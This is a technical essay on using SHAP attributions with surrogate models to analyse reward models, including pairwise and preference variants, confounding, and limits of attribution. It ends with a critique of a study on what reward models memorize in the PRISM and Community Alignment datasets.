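Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the values together with a regression. It rests on the fact that the Shapley values are the numbers φ that minimise:

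Σ k(S) · ( v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φⱼ )²

The outer sum runs over subsets S and the inner sum over the features in S. The weight is k(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ], where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces φ₀ to equal the average prediction and φ₀ plus the SHAP values to equal the surrogate's prediction.

The regression gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets. With 84 features, the 84 subsets that contain a single feature have a total weight of 1, while all the subsets with 42 features have a total weight of 0.05. The algorithm therefore samples subsets in proportion to their weights and runs the regression on the sample. Lundberg and Lee found that this needed fewer predictions than permutation sampling for similar accuracy. The number of predictions per response is the number of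 sampled subsets times the number of background rows, so 2,000 subsets and 100 rows require 200,000 predictions. That is manageable for a small surrogate but would be very slow on the reward model itself.

The structure of trees makes SHAP values easier to compute. A boosted model's prediction is a sum over its trees, so by linearity its SHAP values are sums of the values for single trees. A tree three levels deep has at most seven splits, so it can use at most seven features, which leaves at most 128 subsets per tree to consider instead of 2⁸⁴. Tree SHAP uses this structure by working through each tree's branches, and does not need to sample subsets at random. The original version took some of the correlation between features into account, but Aas and colleagues found that it could still estimate conditional SHAP very inaccurately. Janzing and colleagues report that the developers later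 switched it to marginal averages, so two studies that used "Tree SHAP" may have calculated different things.

For neural networks, Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards from layer to layer. It is fast, but it treats the features as independent and approximates the nonlinear parts of the network with linear ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms and sorts them by how they remove features and how they make the calculation tractable.

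Conditional SHAP is harder to estimate because it requires the distribution of the unknown features for every combination of known ones. With dozens of features, few or no responses match the known values, so researchers have to assume a distribution, such as the multivariate normal, or give more weight to similar responses. Errors in this step change the SHAP values even if the surrogate is perfect.

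A study should therefore state which version and which algorithm it used. Verhoeven and colleagues report estimating "conditional Shapley values" for their neural-network surrogate and reserving 1,000 preference pairs for perturbation. However, the common algorithms estimate marginal SHAP values by replacing feature values with those from a fixed sample. In describing the regression, the researchers name no algorithm that accounts for the correlations between features, so their values may well be marginal.

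### SHAP values for pairs

A researcher who wants to explain the gap between two responses can start with a surrogate h for single responses. SHAP splits each prediction into the baseline plus the credits of the features. If both explanations use the same background sample, the baseline is the same and cancels in the difference:

h(f₁) − h(f₂) = Σ [ φⱼ(f₁) − φⱼ(f₂) ]

The differences between the SHAP values add up to the predicted score gap, and they change sign when the two responses swap places.

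In the first example, the predicted score is 4 for a long, compliant response and 1 for a long, non-compliant one. The difference between their SHAP values is 1.375 − (−1.375) = 2.75 for compliance and 0.875 − 0.625 = 0.25 for length. Length accounts for 0.25 of the 3-point difference in predicted score, even though both responses are long, because length raises the predicted score more when a response complies.

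If this is unwanted, the researcher can use the second response as the entire background sample when explaining the first. Changing length then never alters the prediction, so compliance gets all 3 points. The values also change sign when the responses swap places. However, they now depend entirely on hybrids of the two responses, some of which may combine features in ways that rarely occur.

Many surrogates instead take the feature differences as inputs and predict the gap directly. The baseline then depends on how the researcher ordered the responses. If every row is the chosen response minus the rejected one, the baseline is the surrogate's average predicted advantage for chosen responses, and SHAP does not attribute this average to any feature.

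This has the same effect as subtracting the mean from each feature difference. If chosen responses are 20 words longer on average and the surrogate adds 0.01 points per word, length has a SHAP value of −0.2 in a pair of equally long responses. Here too, randomizing the order within each pair brings the value close to zero.

In Verhoeven and colleagues' study, the baseline is the average prediction of how reliably the reward models rank a pair correctly. A SHAP value of zero for length therefore means that length makes this pair neither easier nor harder to rank than the average pair. The two responses may still differ in length, and length may still affect the reward.

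### Shapley values for preference models

Some models compare two responses and predict which one is preferred, instead of scoring each separately. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) proposes Pref-SHAP, a method for explaining these models.

Running ordinary SHAP on a single list of both responses' features would include each feature twice, which would square the number of subsets. The algorithm would also replace the length of one response while keeping the length of the other, so length would get two separate values. In Hu and colleagues' test, the two values for the same feature were very different on average, although the order of the items was arbitrary.

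Pref-SHAP instead treats a feature as known or unknown in both items at once. For a model g that compares items x and x′, it computes the payoff of a subset S by fixing the features in S at their actual values in both items and averaging g over the other features. Hu and colleagues use conditional averages, but the method also works with marginal ones. Swapping the items changes the sign of every SHAP value. When no features are known, both items are random draws from the same data and g averages zero, so the SHAP values add up to g(x, x′).

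Pref-SHAP is meant for preferences that no ranking can represent, as in rock-paper-scissors. Hu and colleagues simulated 40,000 matches between 1,000 items in three groups. One feature decided matches between groups A and B, two others decided matches between the remaining pairs of groups, and a fourth decided matches within a group. A model that gave each item a single score predicted the results with an AUC of 0.71, while a model that compared items directly reached 0.98. For matches between A and B, Pref-SHAP identified the deciding feature, but subtracting one item's SHAP values from the other's in the single-score model did not. On real data the gain in AUC was smaller. In Pokémon battles, for example, it rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and only Pref-SHAP showed the importance of speed. These comparisons change both the model and the attribution method, so part of the improvement in the explanations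 comes from explaining a more accurate model.

A reward model gives each response one score, so it ranks the responses to a given prompt consistently. If the surrogate also has the form h(f₁) − h(f₂), the Pref-SHAP payoff is the average of h for the first response minus the average of h for the second. Each feature's Pref-SHAP value is then the difference between its SHAP values for the two responses, and Pref-SHAP adds no information beyond them. Pref-SHAP is more useful for a neural network fitted to feature differences, which can predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also suits language models that judge two responses side by side.

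Hu and colleagues also define a separate payoff for context, such as the court surface in a tennis match. For a reward model, the context would be the prompt. In the earlier example, refusing is worth 2 points on harmful requests and −2 on harmless ones, and the two kinds of request are equally common. If one response to a harmful request refuses and the other doesn't, the gap between them is 2 points. The average gap is zero if only the request is known, so refusal gets all 2 points. The average is also zero if only the responses are known, so the harmfulness of the request gets all 2 points as well. Adding the two values would count the same 2 points twice.

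## When an attribution on the surrogate holds for the reward model

Verhoeven and colleagues interpret their SHAP values on the assumption that the regressions are "reasonable proxies" for the reward models. How good a proxy must be depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A surrogate can predict scores well enough but still poorly predict how a score would change if someone changed the response.

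### Prediction, association and effect

Suppose refusal has a large positive SHAP value in responses that refuse. A researcher might conclude any of the following about the reward model r:

| Claim | What would have to be positive |
|---|---|
| Refusal helps predict the score | The loss in held-out R² when the researcher removes refusal from the features and refits the surrogate |
| Responses that refuse score higher, with the other measured features equal | m(refusal, z) − m(no refusal, z), where m is the average score for given features and z stands for the other features |
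| Making a response refuse would raise its score | r(x, y′) − r(x, y), where y′ is the response y after the change |

All of these claims require a target that reflects only the reward model, such as the score gap, and features that measure what their names suggest.

The surrogate must also be accurate on the responses the claim is about, not just on average. If equally accurate surrogates divide the credit between two features differently, the claim should be about the two features together.

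The causal claim that making a response refuse would raise its score also requires that there be no confounders, which are unmeasured properties that tend to accompany refusal and themselves affect the score.

It also needs a definition of the change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal counterfactual answer as one in which only a single attribute and whatever it affects change, while everything else that produced the original answer stays the same. The paper calls generating such texts intractable and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations.

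Even without a confounder, this definition can give a different answer from a comparison that holds other features equal. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.5 points for an apology and adds 0.01 points per word. Among responses of equal length, those that apologize score 0.5 points lower. But adding a 20-word apology to a response lowers its score by only 0.3 points, because the 20 extra words add 0.2 points.

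Verhoeven and colleagues take a feature's mean SHAP value in pairs where only the chosen response has the feature, and subtract its mean in pairs where only the rejected response has it. They describe the result as the effect of switching the two responses, "all else held equal". This description is correct for a surrogate that adds up separate contributions from each feature. If the surrogate includes interactions between features, a feature's SHAP value also depends on the other features, which may differ between the two groups of pairs. Even without interactions, the result describes the surrogate, not the effect of editing a response. They state in their limitations section that their findings are associations rather than causal estimates.

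### How fitting error gets into the SHAP values

Even a claim about associations can fail if the surrogate does not match the average score m(z). Write the surrogate's prediction as ĝ(z) = m(z) + h(z), where h(z) is the fitting error. SHAP's payoffs are averages of predictions, so each payoff for ĝ is the payoff for m plus the payoff for h. By the linearity of Shapley values:

φⱼ(ĝ) = φⱼ(m) + φⱼ(h)

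The surrogate's SHAP values equal those of a perfect surrogate plus those of the fitting error. This holds for marginal and conditional SHAP if every term uses the same version and background sample. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, warn that it can fail for methods that replace the marginal or conditional averages with calculations based on a model's internal structure, as the original Tree SHAP did.

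How large can φⱼ(h) be? Every payoff of h is an average of fitting errors, so it lies between −max|h| and max|h|. When feature j becomes known, the payoff can therefore change by at most 2·max|h|. The Shapley value is a weighted average of such changes, which gives:

|φⱼ(h)| ≤ 2·max|h|

A surrogate with a high R² can still have large errors on some responses, because R² depends on the average squared error. Suppose the reward model's scores have a variance of 4 and refusals make up 1 percent of responses. The surrogate predicts refusals 2 points too high and has no fitting error on any other response. The mean squared fitting error is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04, which lowers R² by only 0.04 / 4 = 0.01. But the marginal SHAP value of refusal is 1.98 points too high for every refusal.

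For conditional SHAP, a small average fitting error at least guarantees that the SHAP errors are small on average. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a result that implies:

E Σ φⱼ(h)² ≤ E h²

The sum runs over the features and E is the average over the data. The earlier surrogate had an R² of 0.55, which left 1.8 of the variance of 4 unexplained. If missing information accounts for 1.6 of this, the mean squared fitting error is 0.2, and the root mean square error of the SHAP values is at most 0.45 points for all features combined. If missing information accounts for only 0.4, the limit is 1.18 points. R² alone is therefore not enough to tell how accurate the SHAP values are, even on average.

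Marginal SHAP has no such guarantee when features depend strongly on each other. Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example of a function that shrinks towards zero on the data while its marginal SHAP values grow without limit. A milder case could easily occur in a surrogate that includes two measures of length. Let x₁ be the number of words and x₂ the number of tokens, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.99. If the fitting error is h = x₁ − x₂, its mean square is 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02, so a typical error is 0.14 points. Marginal SHAP attributes x₁ to the word count and −x₂ to the token count. Each of these attribution errors is typically 1 point, about seven times the typical fitting error.

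For a response two standard deviations above average on both counts, the surrogate's prediction is exactly right. But marginal SHAP attributes 2 points too many to the word count and 2 too few to the token count, because it uses predictions for responses with many words and few tokens, which don't exist. With jointly normal features, the conditional SHAP errors are typically only 0.07 points each.

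Adding the marginal values of the two counts also helps, because their errors cancel, leaving only h. Miroshnikov and colleagues go further and treat each group of dependent features as a single player when calculating Shapley values. If the groups are independent of one another, their marginal and conditional values coincide, and marginal SHAP gains the stability of conditional SHAP.

### SHAP values and what-if questions

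Even if the surrogate fits the reward model exactly, a SHAP value can mislead someone who wants to know how a prediction would change if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a Shapley value near zero does not, in general, show that a feature has no effect. They cite an analysis of clinical trials that made this inference about the effect of an eligibility criterion on patients' survival results.

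Suppose a surrogate's only feature is length, and its predicted score rises from 0 by 0.01 points per word up to 400 words, then falls by 0.005 points per word. A 500-word response gets a prediction of 3.5. If the average prediction is 2, length has a SHAP value of +1.5, even though adding another word would lower the prediction. The SHAP value measures the difference between this prediction and the average, so it doesn't show whether the predicted score is rising or falling with length at 500 words.

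Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a researcher uses the SHAP values of one case to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. They prove that the researcher's worst-case probability of recognising a rising function and worst-case probability of recognising a falling one, each taken over all models under consideration, add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

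The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency property of Shapley values. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP has both properties. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features correlate, since it can assign credit to a feature the model does not use. But with length as the only feature, the two versions are identical, so the example of the 500-word response applies to both.

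The model class must also include piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do. The proof starts with any behaviour near the case, such as a rising line, and any SHAP value. It then changes the function elsewhere so that the average prediction gives that SHAP value. As a result, a rising model and a falling one can have the same SHAP value.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked how often SHAP misleads on a simple family of functions, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the background data, SHAP gave the wrong sign for the slope at x = 1 in a quarter to a half of cases.

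They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (on topics such as wine and credit approval) and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested whether attributions could predict which direction raised the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP's accuracy was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the test case, sometimes did much better on the tables. On the images, no method did much better than guessing.

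These results concern questions about a single case, and they only partly apply to surrogate studies. In a linear model, dividing a feature's marginal SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives the coefficient exactly. If the surrogate is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then plotting SHAP values against feature values for many responses shows the shape of each function. In the length example, the plot would show the decline after 400 words. The theorem also doesn't cover yes/no labels, because it assumes features with more than a few possible values.

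SHAP values for yes/no labels can still mislead when features interact. Suppose refusing raises the predicted score by 2 points on harmful requests and lowers it by 4 points on harmless ones. Ten percent of requests are harmful, and half of the responses to each kind of request are refusals. When a response refuses a harmful request, refusal gets a SHAP value of −0.35, even though the prediction would be 2 points lower if the response had not refused. The value is negative because SHAP partly averages over cases in which the kind of request is unknown, and most requests are harmless.

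Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature's value and calculating the model's prediction again. For a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they estimate that about 20,000 predictions are enough to detect, with a success rate over 90 percent, whether a 5 percent change in ten features can change the output by more than 1 percent. By the same formula, a single feature requires only five predictions. A yes/no feature requires only two, one with the feature and one without it. Surrogates take so little compute to run that there is little reason to infer these differences from SHAP values.

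Attribution methods can fail even on very simple functions when features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result that needs only one group of correlated features, and argues that this is more surprising than a failure on complex functions. It also proves a positive result for methods that assign credit to groups of features.

### Using the surrogate to learn about the reward model

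Changing a feature in the surrogate shows how the surrogate responds, not how the reward model would. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for analysing a model. An auditor wants to know how the model itself behaves and may test it on unrealistic inputs. A scientist uses the model to learn about the phenomenon it represents, so only realistic inputs are relevant.

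In a surrogate study, the developer wants to audit the reward model but runs SHAP on the surrogate. The reward model is then the phenomenon being studied and the surrogate is a model of it, so the stricter rules for scientific inference apply.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose five steps. The researcher writes the question as a formula, checks whether a perfect predictor would be enough to answer it, chooses a method that would give the right answer for that predictor, applies the method to the actual model, and estimates the uncertainty. In their example, the question is how students' mathematics grades relate to their Portuguese grades, and a neural network predicts the mathematics grades from all the available information about the students. Averaging its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade answers the question, because a perfect predictor would give the correct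 average.

The same steps work for a reward model. A perfect surrogate predicts m(z), so averaging its predictions over all refusals gives their average score. We can also use it to check whether refusals score higher than non-refusals when the other measured features are equal, as long as the data contain both kinds of response with the same values of those features.

For that second question, Freiesleben and colleagues suggest individual conditional expectation curves, which show how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. These curves answer the question more directly than SHAP does. For the question of a feature's "fair share" in a prediction, they suggest conditional Shapley values. They consider marginal sampling inadequate for scientific inference because it creates unrealistic cases, though it may still be useful in an audit.

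The uncertainty comes from both the model and the data used to calculate the averages. In the grades example, most of it came from the model. The relationship was clear for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but very uncertain outside that range, where there were few students. The confidence intervals assume that the learning algorithm would find the perfect predictor on average over many training sets, which Freiesleben and colleagues admit is strong and untestable.

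Freiesleben and colleagues recommend learning from a model when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure. They advise against it when there is a more reliable way to calculate the property of interest. This is a serious objection to surrogates for reward models, because researchers can easily get the reward model's actual score for any text. A researcher interested in one or two features can match responses on those features and compare their actual scores. A surrogate is more useful when there are dozens of features and few responses match on all of them.

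### High fidelity despite a confounder

The causal claim can be wrong even if the surrogate has no fitting error and the researcher avoids the problems with SHAP by reading the coefficients of a linear regression instead.

Let A be the accuracy of a response and L its length, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is r = 2A, so it ignores length. In the data, longer responses tend to be more accurate, and the correlation between A and L is ρ. The researcher measures only length. The regression then has this slope:

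cov(L, r) / var(L) = 2ρ

The surrogate's R² is the squared correlation between length and the score, ρ². With ρ = 0.6, the slope is 1.2 and R² is 0.36. With ρ = 0.95, the slope is 1.9 and R² is 0.90. In both cases, lengthening a response without changing its accuracy does not change the score. As the correlation between length and accuracy gets stronger, the surrogate predicts the score better but exaggerates the effect of length more.

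Now consider a second reward model with r = 1.2L + e, where e has a variance of 2.56 and is the effect of a property unrelated to length. The slope is again 1.2, the variance of the scores is again 4, and R² is again 0.36. If all the variables are jointly normal, lengths and scores have exactly the same joint distribution for both reward models, so no check on the surrogate could distinguish between them. But lengthening a response by one standard deviation adds 1.2 points under the second reward model and nothing under the first.

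A confounder can also hide a real effect, so a low attribution does not prove that a feature has no effect. If the reward model is r = 2A − 1.2L and ρ is 0.6, the slope on length is 2 × 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. Length appears irrelevant, although making a response one standard deviation longer lowers its reward by 1.2 points.

Comparing responses to the same prompt does not remove this kind of confounder, because accuracy differs between those responses. In this example, adding accuracy to the regression would give the correct coefficients, 2 for accuracy and 0 for length. If the accuracy label were noisy, however, the regression would still attribute some of accuracy's effect to length.

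Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction for each value of one feature, gives a causal effect if the model predicts optimally and the other features in the regression meet the "backdoor criterion". To meet it, the other features must block every connection between the plotted feature and the score except that feature's own effect, and none of them may be a consequence of the plotted feature.

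Both conditions are hard to meet for text. A skilled writer or a capable chat model may produce responses that are longer, more accurate, better organised and more relevant at once, and any of these properties could be a confounder if the researcher leaves it out. But adding features can break the second condition. A worked example makes a response longer, so holding length constant removes part of the example's effect on the score.

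An attribute's association with reward can differ greatly from its effect on reward. *RATE* (2024) estimates effects by having a language model rewrite responses, and its estimates differed substantially from those of a naive baseline across several reward models, attributes and datasets.

### Features the reward model never receives

The reward model never receives metadata such as the user's education or the name of the chat model. Correcting a user's education in the dataset without changing the text would not change any score, so that entry has no causal effect on the scores. If education has a large SHAP value, the association must come through the text or the choice of target.

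The more interesting explanation is that the metadata is associated with the reward through differences in the text. Users with different levels of education may ask different questions or phrase them differently, and chat models have recognisable styles. To learn something about the reward model from this, the researcher has to identify which properties of the text create the association. One test is to add likely properties to the surrogate and see whether the metadata's contribution disappears.

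Verhoeven and colleagues looked for such properties in Community Alignment, where users with at most secondary education stood out. They found no difference between these users and others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. They conclude that the reward models memorise the trait through these users' prompts and preferences, but they do not identify what in the text reveals it.

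The surrogate's target can create an association with user traits even when the text is identical. Some users in Community Alignment saw the same prompt and responses. Suppose two of them choose different responses, and a reward model scores the first response 2.7 points higher. The model gives a probability of 0.94 to one user's choice and 0.06 to the other's, although its scores are the same for both. If choosing the second response is more common among less educated users, education helps predict this probability. It would not help predict the score gap, as long as the order of the two responses does not depend on the user's choice.

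The same issue arose with COMPAS, a proprietary model that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Race can be important in an explanation model without being important to COMPAS itself, because race correlates with other variables. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) cites an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica as a warning about this.

Metadata can still be useful, because a reward model can treat groups of users differently without receiving information about group membership, and a developer may want to know about such differences whatever their cause. But the developer should conclude that scores or errors differ between groups, not that the reward model uses education or race.

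### When an association is enough

A developer does not always need a causal claim, for example when auditing the preference data. If length and accuracy correlate at 0.95 in the training pairs, a reward model has little chance to learn which of them people care about. The developer can fix this by collecting short accurate responses and long inaccurate ones, which would be worth doing whichever property the current reward model rewards.

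Associations can also show where to test a reward model. If the model ranks pairs from one group of users less reliably, a developer can exclude that group from the training data for later models and evaluate them on it. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend evaluating on particular user groups or chat models that were excluded from training. The recommendation does not depend on what causes the difference in reliability.

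Researchers can also use a surrogate to choose which hypotheses to test first. Testing the effects of all 84 features in Verhoeven and colleagues' study would require thousands of edited responses, with checks that each edit changed only the intended feature. Attributions on the surrogate can narrow the first round to ten features. Some of these will be false leads, which the tests should expose. The greater risk is missing a feature because a confounder hides its effect, since nobody will test a feature whose attribution is close to zero. Testing a few features with low attributions would give some idea of how often this happens.

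The defence does not extend to changing the reward. Suppose a developer finds a slope of 1.2 on length and subtracts 1.2L from every score to remove the bias. If the reward model is r = 1.2L + e, the subtraction removes the bias and leaves e. If it is r = 2A, the new reward is 2A − 1.2L, which penalises long responses although the original reward did not depend on length. A chat model trained on the new reward would learn to give up some accuracy for brevity.

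Predicting what reinforcement learning will do also requires a causal claim. During training, the chat model can change its responses in ways that break the correlations in the preference data, for instance by making them longer but no more accurate. Under r = 2A, this padding doesn't change the reward, while under r = 1.2L + e, it raises the reward by 1.2 points per standard deviation of length. To find out which applies, the developer has to change the length of responses without changing their accuracy, then score them with the reward model.

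## A study of what reward models memorize

A reward model may rank a training pair correctly because it has learned a rule that covers the pair or because it has memorized the answer. Verhoeven and colleagues trained many reward models to distinguish these cases, then used a surrogate and SHAP to find which features are associated with each. Their study is the fullest use of the method on reward models so far.

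### Counterfactual memorization

A high probability for the human choice in a training pair doesn't prove memorization, since a reward model also ranks many pairs correctly without having seen them. In 2020 Vitaly Feldman proposed comparing models that trained on an example with models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted this idea to language models. For a training example x and a measure M of how well a model does on it:

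mem(x) = E[ M(model trained with x) ] − E[ M(model trained without x) ]

The averages are over random subsets of the training data and the randomness of training. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition and treats a large difference as a sign that a model does well on the example because it trained on it.

For a reward model, M is the probability that it gives to the human choice in a pair. Verhoeven and colleagues average M over the models that trained on the pair to get training memorization (TM), and over the models that did not to get testing generalization (TG). Counterfactual memorization (CM) is TM − TG. A pair with a TM of 0.95 and a TG of 0.93 has a CM of only 0.02, because the models could rank it correctly without training on it. If TG were 0.40, CM would be 0.55.

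A low CM can also mean that a pair is too hard to memorize. Zhang and colleagues found that memorization was highest for texts of intermediate difficulty, because even models trained on the hardest texts performed poorly on them.

### Twenty-five reward models per dataset

The study used two datasets in which people rated or chose among chat models' responses to their own prompts:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment (English part) |
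|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,400 | 770 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Source of the responses | 21 chat models in the first turn, then one model per conversation | One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| What users recorded | A score from 1 to 100 for each response | The best of four responses |
| Reward models' accuracy | 63% | 69% |

Each reward model started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. The researchers froze its weights and trained a set of added ones, about 2 percent of the total. They expect such models to memorize less than fully trained ones. Training took one pass over the chosen responses and then three over the preference pairs. Validation accuracy peaked after the first pass over the pairs, at 65 percent on PRISM and 72 percent on Community Alignment. The researchers continued training to study memorization, so their results describe reward models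 trained past that peak. In Zhang and colleagues' language models, memorization kept growing with the number of passes.

For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that every pair was in 20 training sets and missing from 5. They held out whole users to keep a user's tastes from leaking into the test data through other pairs. They searched for an assignment in which no two users shared more than three of their five held-out runs.

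Because the study held out whole users, CM can reflect what a model learned about a user as well as what it memorized about a pair. An average user contributed about 41 pairs in PRISM and 178 in Community Alignment, and the models used to compute TG had seen none of that user's pairs. If a user prefers short answers and writes in a recognisable way, a model can learn this from the user's other pairs and rank a pair correctly without having stored it. The researchers acknowledge that they may confuse differences between users with differences between pairs, but consider this unlikely because CM varied much more within users than between them.

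### What the surrogate predicts

The surrogate, a three-layer neural network, predicts each of these targets from the 84 annotated features and the datasets' metadata. Its R² on a random 20 percent of pairs was:

| Target | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| TM (pairs the models trained on) | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| TG (held-out pairs) | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| CM (the difference) | 0.39 | 0.33 |

CM is harder to predict partly because a feature that raises TM and TG equally has no effect on their difference.

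These targets are the reward model's preference probability for the response that the person chose, so they measure agreement with people rather than reward. This matters little for features that change sign when the two responses are swapped, such as the difference in length. A reward model that favours long responses will agree with people more often when they chose the longer one, so a positive slope on the length difference means that the model favours length. The user's education stays the same when the responses are swapped, so its slope shows only whether the reward models agree with some users more often than with others.

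The paper gives no unit for the targets. On Community Alignment, the features for preference margin have a combined mean absolute SHAP value of 0.83 for TM. That is hardly possible if the target is a probability, especially since most pairs have a TM close to 1. The surrogate presumably predicted a rescaled target, such as log odds.

The three surrogates are at least consistent with one another, and their targets seem to share a unit, whatever it is. Since CM is TM minus TG, each CM slope should equal the TM slope minus the TG slope if the surrogates fit well. On PRISM, the slope for preference margin is 0.45 for TM and 0.14 for TG, a difference of 0.31, and the separately fitted surrogate for CM gives 0.30. For partial compliance, the slopes are 0.14 for TM and 0.39 for TG, and the difference of −0.25 is exactly the slope for CM.

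### Four summaries of a feature

Verhoeven and colleagues condense each feature's SHAP values into four numbers, each of which hides something.

The mean absolute SHAP value omits the direction of an effect and mixes its strength with how often the feature varies. For example, only 1.2 percent of PRISM pairs differ in the flag for non-English responses, so the flag's mean absolute value for TG rounds to 0.00, although its slope is −0.13, about the same as the slope for refusal. The mean absolute value also can't be negative, so random errors in the surrogate add to it, and a useless feature still gets a small positive value.

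The correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values shows the direction of the effect but not its size. In a linear surrogate with marginal SHAP, the correlation is 1 or −1 however small the coefficient is. It can also be close to zero for a strong nonlinear effect. Pairs tended to be easier to rank when the responses differed greatly in emotion in either direction, a pattern that a correlation would not show.

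The paper describes its slope as the expected change in the SHAP value when the feature rises by one unit. That would be:

corr(φⱼ, xⱼ) · sd(φⱼ) / sd(xⱼ)

The formula it prints is different, with ŷ for the surrogate's prediction:

corr(φⱼ, ŷ) · sd(ŷ) / sd(φⱼ)

This is the expected change in the prediction when the SHAP value rises by one unit. If the features' contributions are independent, it equals 1 for every feature, because SHAP values add up to the prediction.

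The published slopes are far from 1 and fit the description better than the printed formula. For a yes/no feature that is present in a share p of pairs, a surrogate that adds β when the feature is present gives a SHAP value of β(1 − p) in those pairs and −βp in the others. The mean absolute value is then 2p(1 − p)|β|. On Community Alignment, users with at most a secondary education contributed 22 percent of pairs, and the slope for TG is −0.82. The mean absolute value should therefore be about 0.28, and the paper reports 0.31. The mistake thus seems to be in the printed formula, not the results. Slopes still depend on each feature's unit, so the slope for one extra word cannot be compared with the slope for one extra sentence.

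A feature's harmonic mean rank is the reciprocal of the mean of 1/rank, where rank is its position within a pair when features are ordered by the size of their SHAP values. The mean covers only pairs in which the feature is active. A feature that ranks 1st in half of its pairs and 100th in the other half gets 1.98, about the same as one that always ranks 2nd. Features that sometimes dominate therefore rank well, and the measure doesn't show how often they have no effect. On Community Alignment, refusal has an almost perfect rank of 1.07 for TM, but the two responses differ in refusal in only about 14 pairs (0.01 percent).

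### Adding up blocks of features

The researchers also group the features into blocks, such as emotions or complexity, and sum the SHAP values within each block before computing the summaries, so opposite contributions cancel. In PRISM, the mean absolute values for TG add up to about 0.84 across the 23 dialogue acts and 0.52 across the complexity features. When the values are first summed within each pair, the figure drops to 0.13 for dialogue acts but only to 0.36 for complexity, because the complexity features mostly contribute in the same direction.

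Summing the SHAP values of a block's features can give a different result from treating the block as a single player. Suppose a surrogate adds 1 point only when a response is long, uses complex words and complies with the request, and every response in the background sample lacks all three features. For a response with all three, the features share the point equally, so a complexity block made up of length and complex words gets 2/3. If the block is treated as one player, it and compliance each get 1/2. Summing therefore favours blocks that contribute several features to an interaction with another block. When features in different blocks don't interact, marginal SHAP gives the same result either way.

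The main blocks have these mean absolute values:

| Block | PRISM, TM | PRISM, TG | Community, TM | Community, TG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's identity | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Preference margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| User metadata | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Complexity, including length | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as compliance and refusal | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
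| Emotions | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

### Preference margin

The preference margin is how strongly the person preferred the chosen response, measured in PRISM as the difference between the two scores out of 100. A larger margin correlates with a higher TM and, much more weakly, with a higher TG. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models "misallocate" memorization. They argue that a reward model should memorize close or controversial pairs that its general rules can't settle, but these models memorize easy ones.

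The training loss offers a simpler explanation for PRISM. It included the margin, following a method from Meta's Llama 2:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

Here m is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on which quarter of the data the margin falls into. (The paper prints the margin with a plus sign and subtracts the chosen response's score from itself, both apparently misprints.) A pair with m = 1 needs a score gap one point larger than a pair with m = 0 to reach the same loss. If training brings the m = 1 pair to a gap of 3 and the m = 0 pair to a gap of 2, their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.88. The loss therefore ties TM directly to the margin, but it has no such direct effect on held-out pairs. The researchers call the PRISM result "not altogether surprising" for this reason.

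Community Alignment is a partial answer to this objection because its reward models were trained without a margin. One sentence in the appendix has this reversed, but its stated reason, that the dataset has no scores, shows that a "not" is missing. The margin features still have the largest SHAP values for TM, 0.83, against 0.38 for TG.

However, these features differ from those in PRISM. Since users only picked the best response, the researchers estimated the margin from prompts that several users had seen. One feature is the difference between the shares of users who chose each response. The other is the entropy of the choices, which is high when users disagree.

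Suppose three users chose response A and a fourth chose B. A reward model has only one score gap between A and B, and the gap that best fits these choices gives A a probability of 0.75. Even for a model with unlimited capacity, TM would be 0.75 for the three users and 0.25 for the fourth. The margin predicts TM here because the labels contradict each other, so the model cannot memorize them all.

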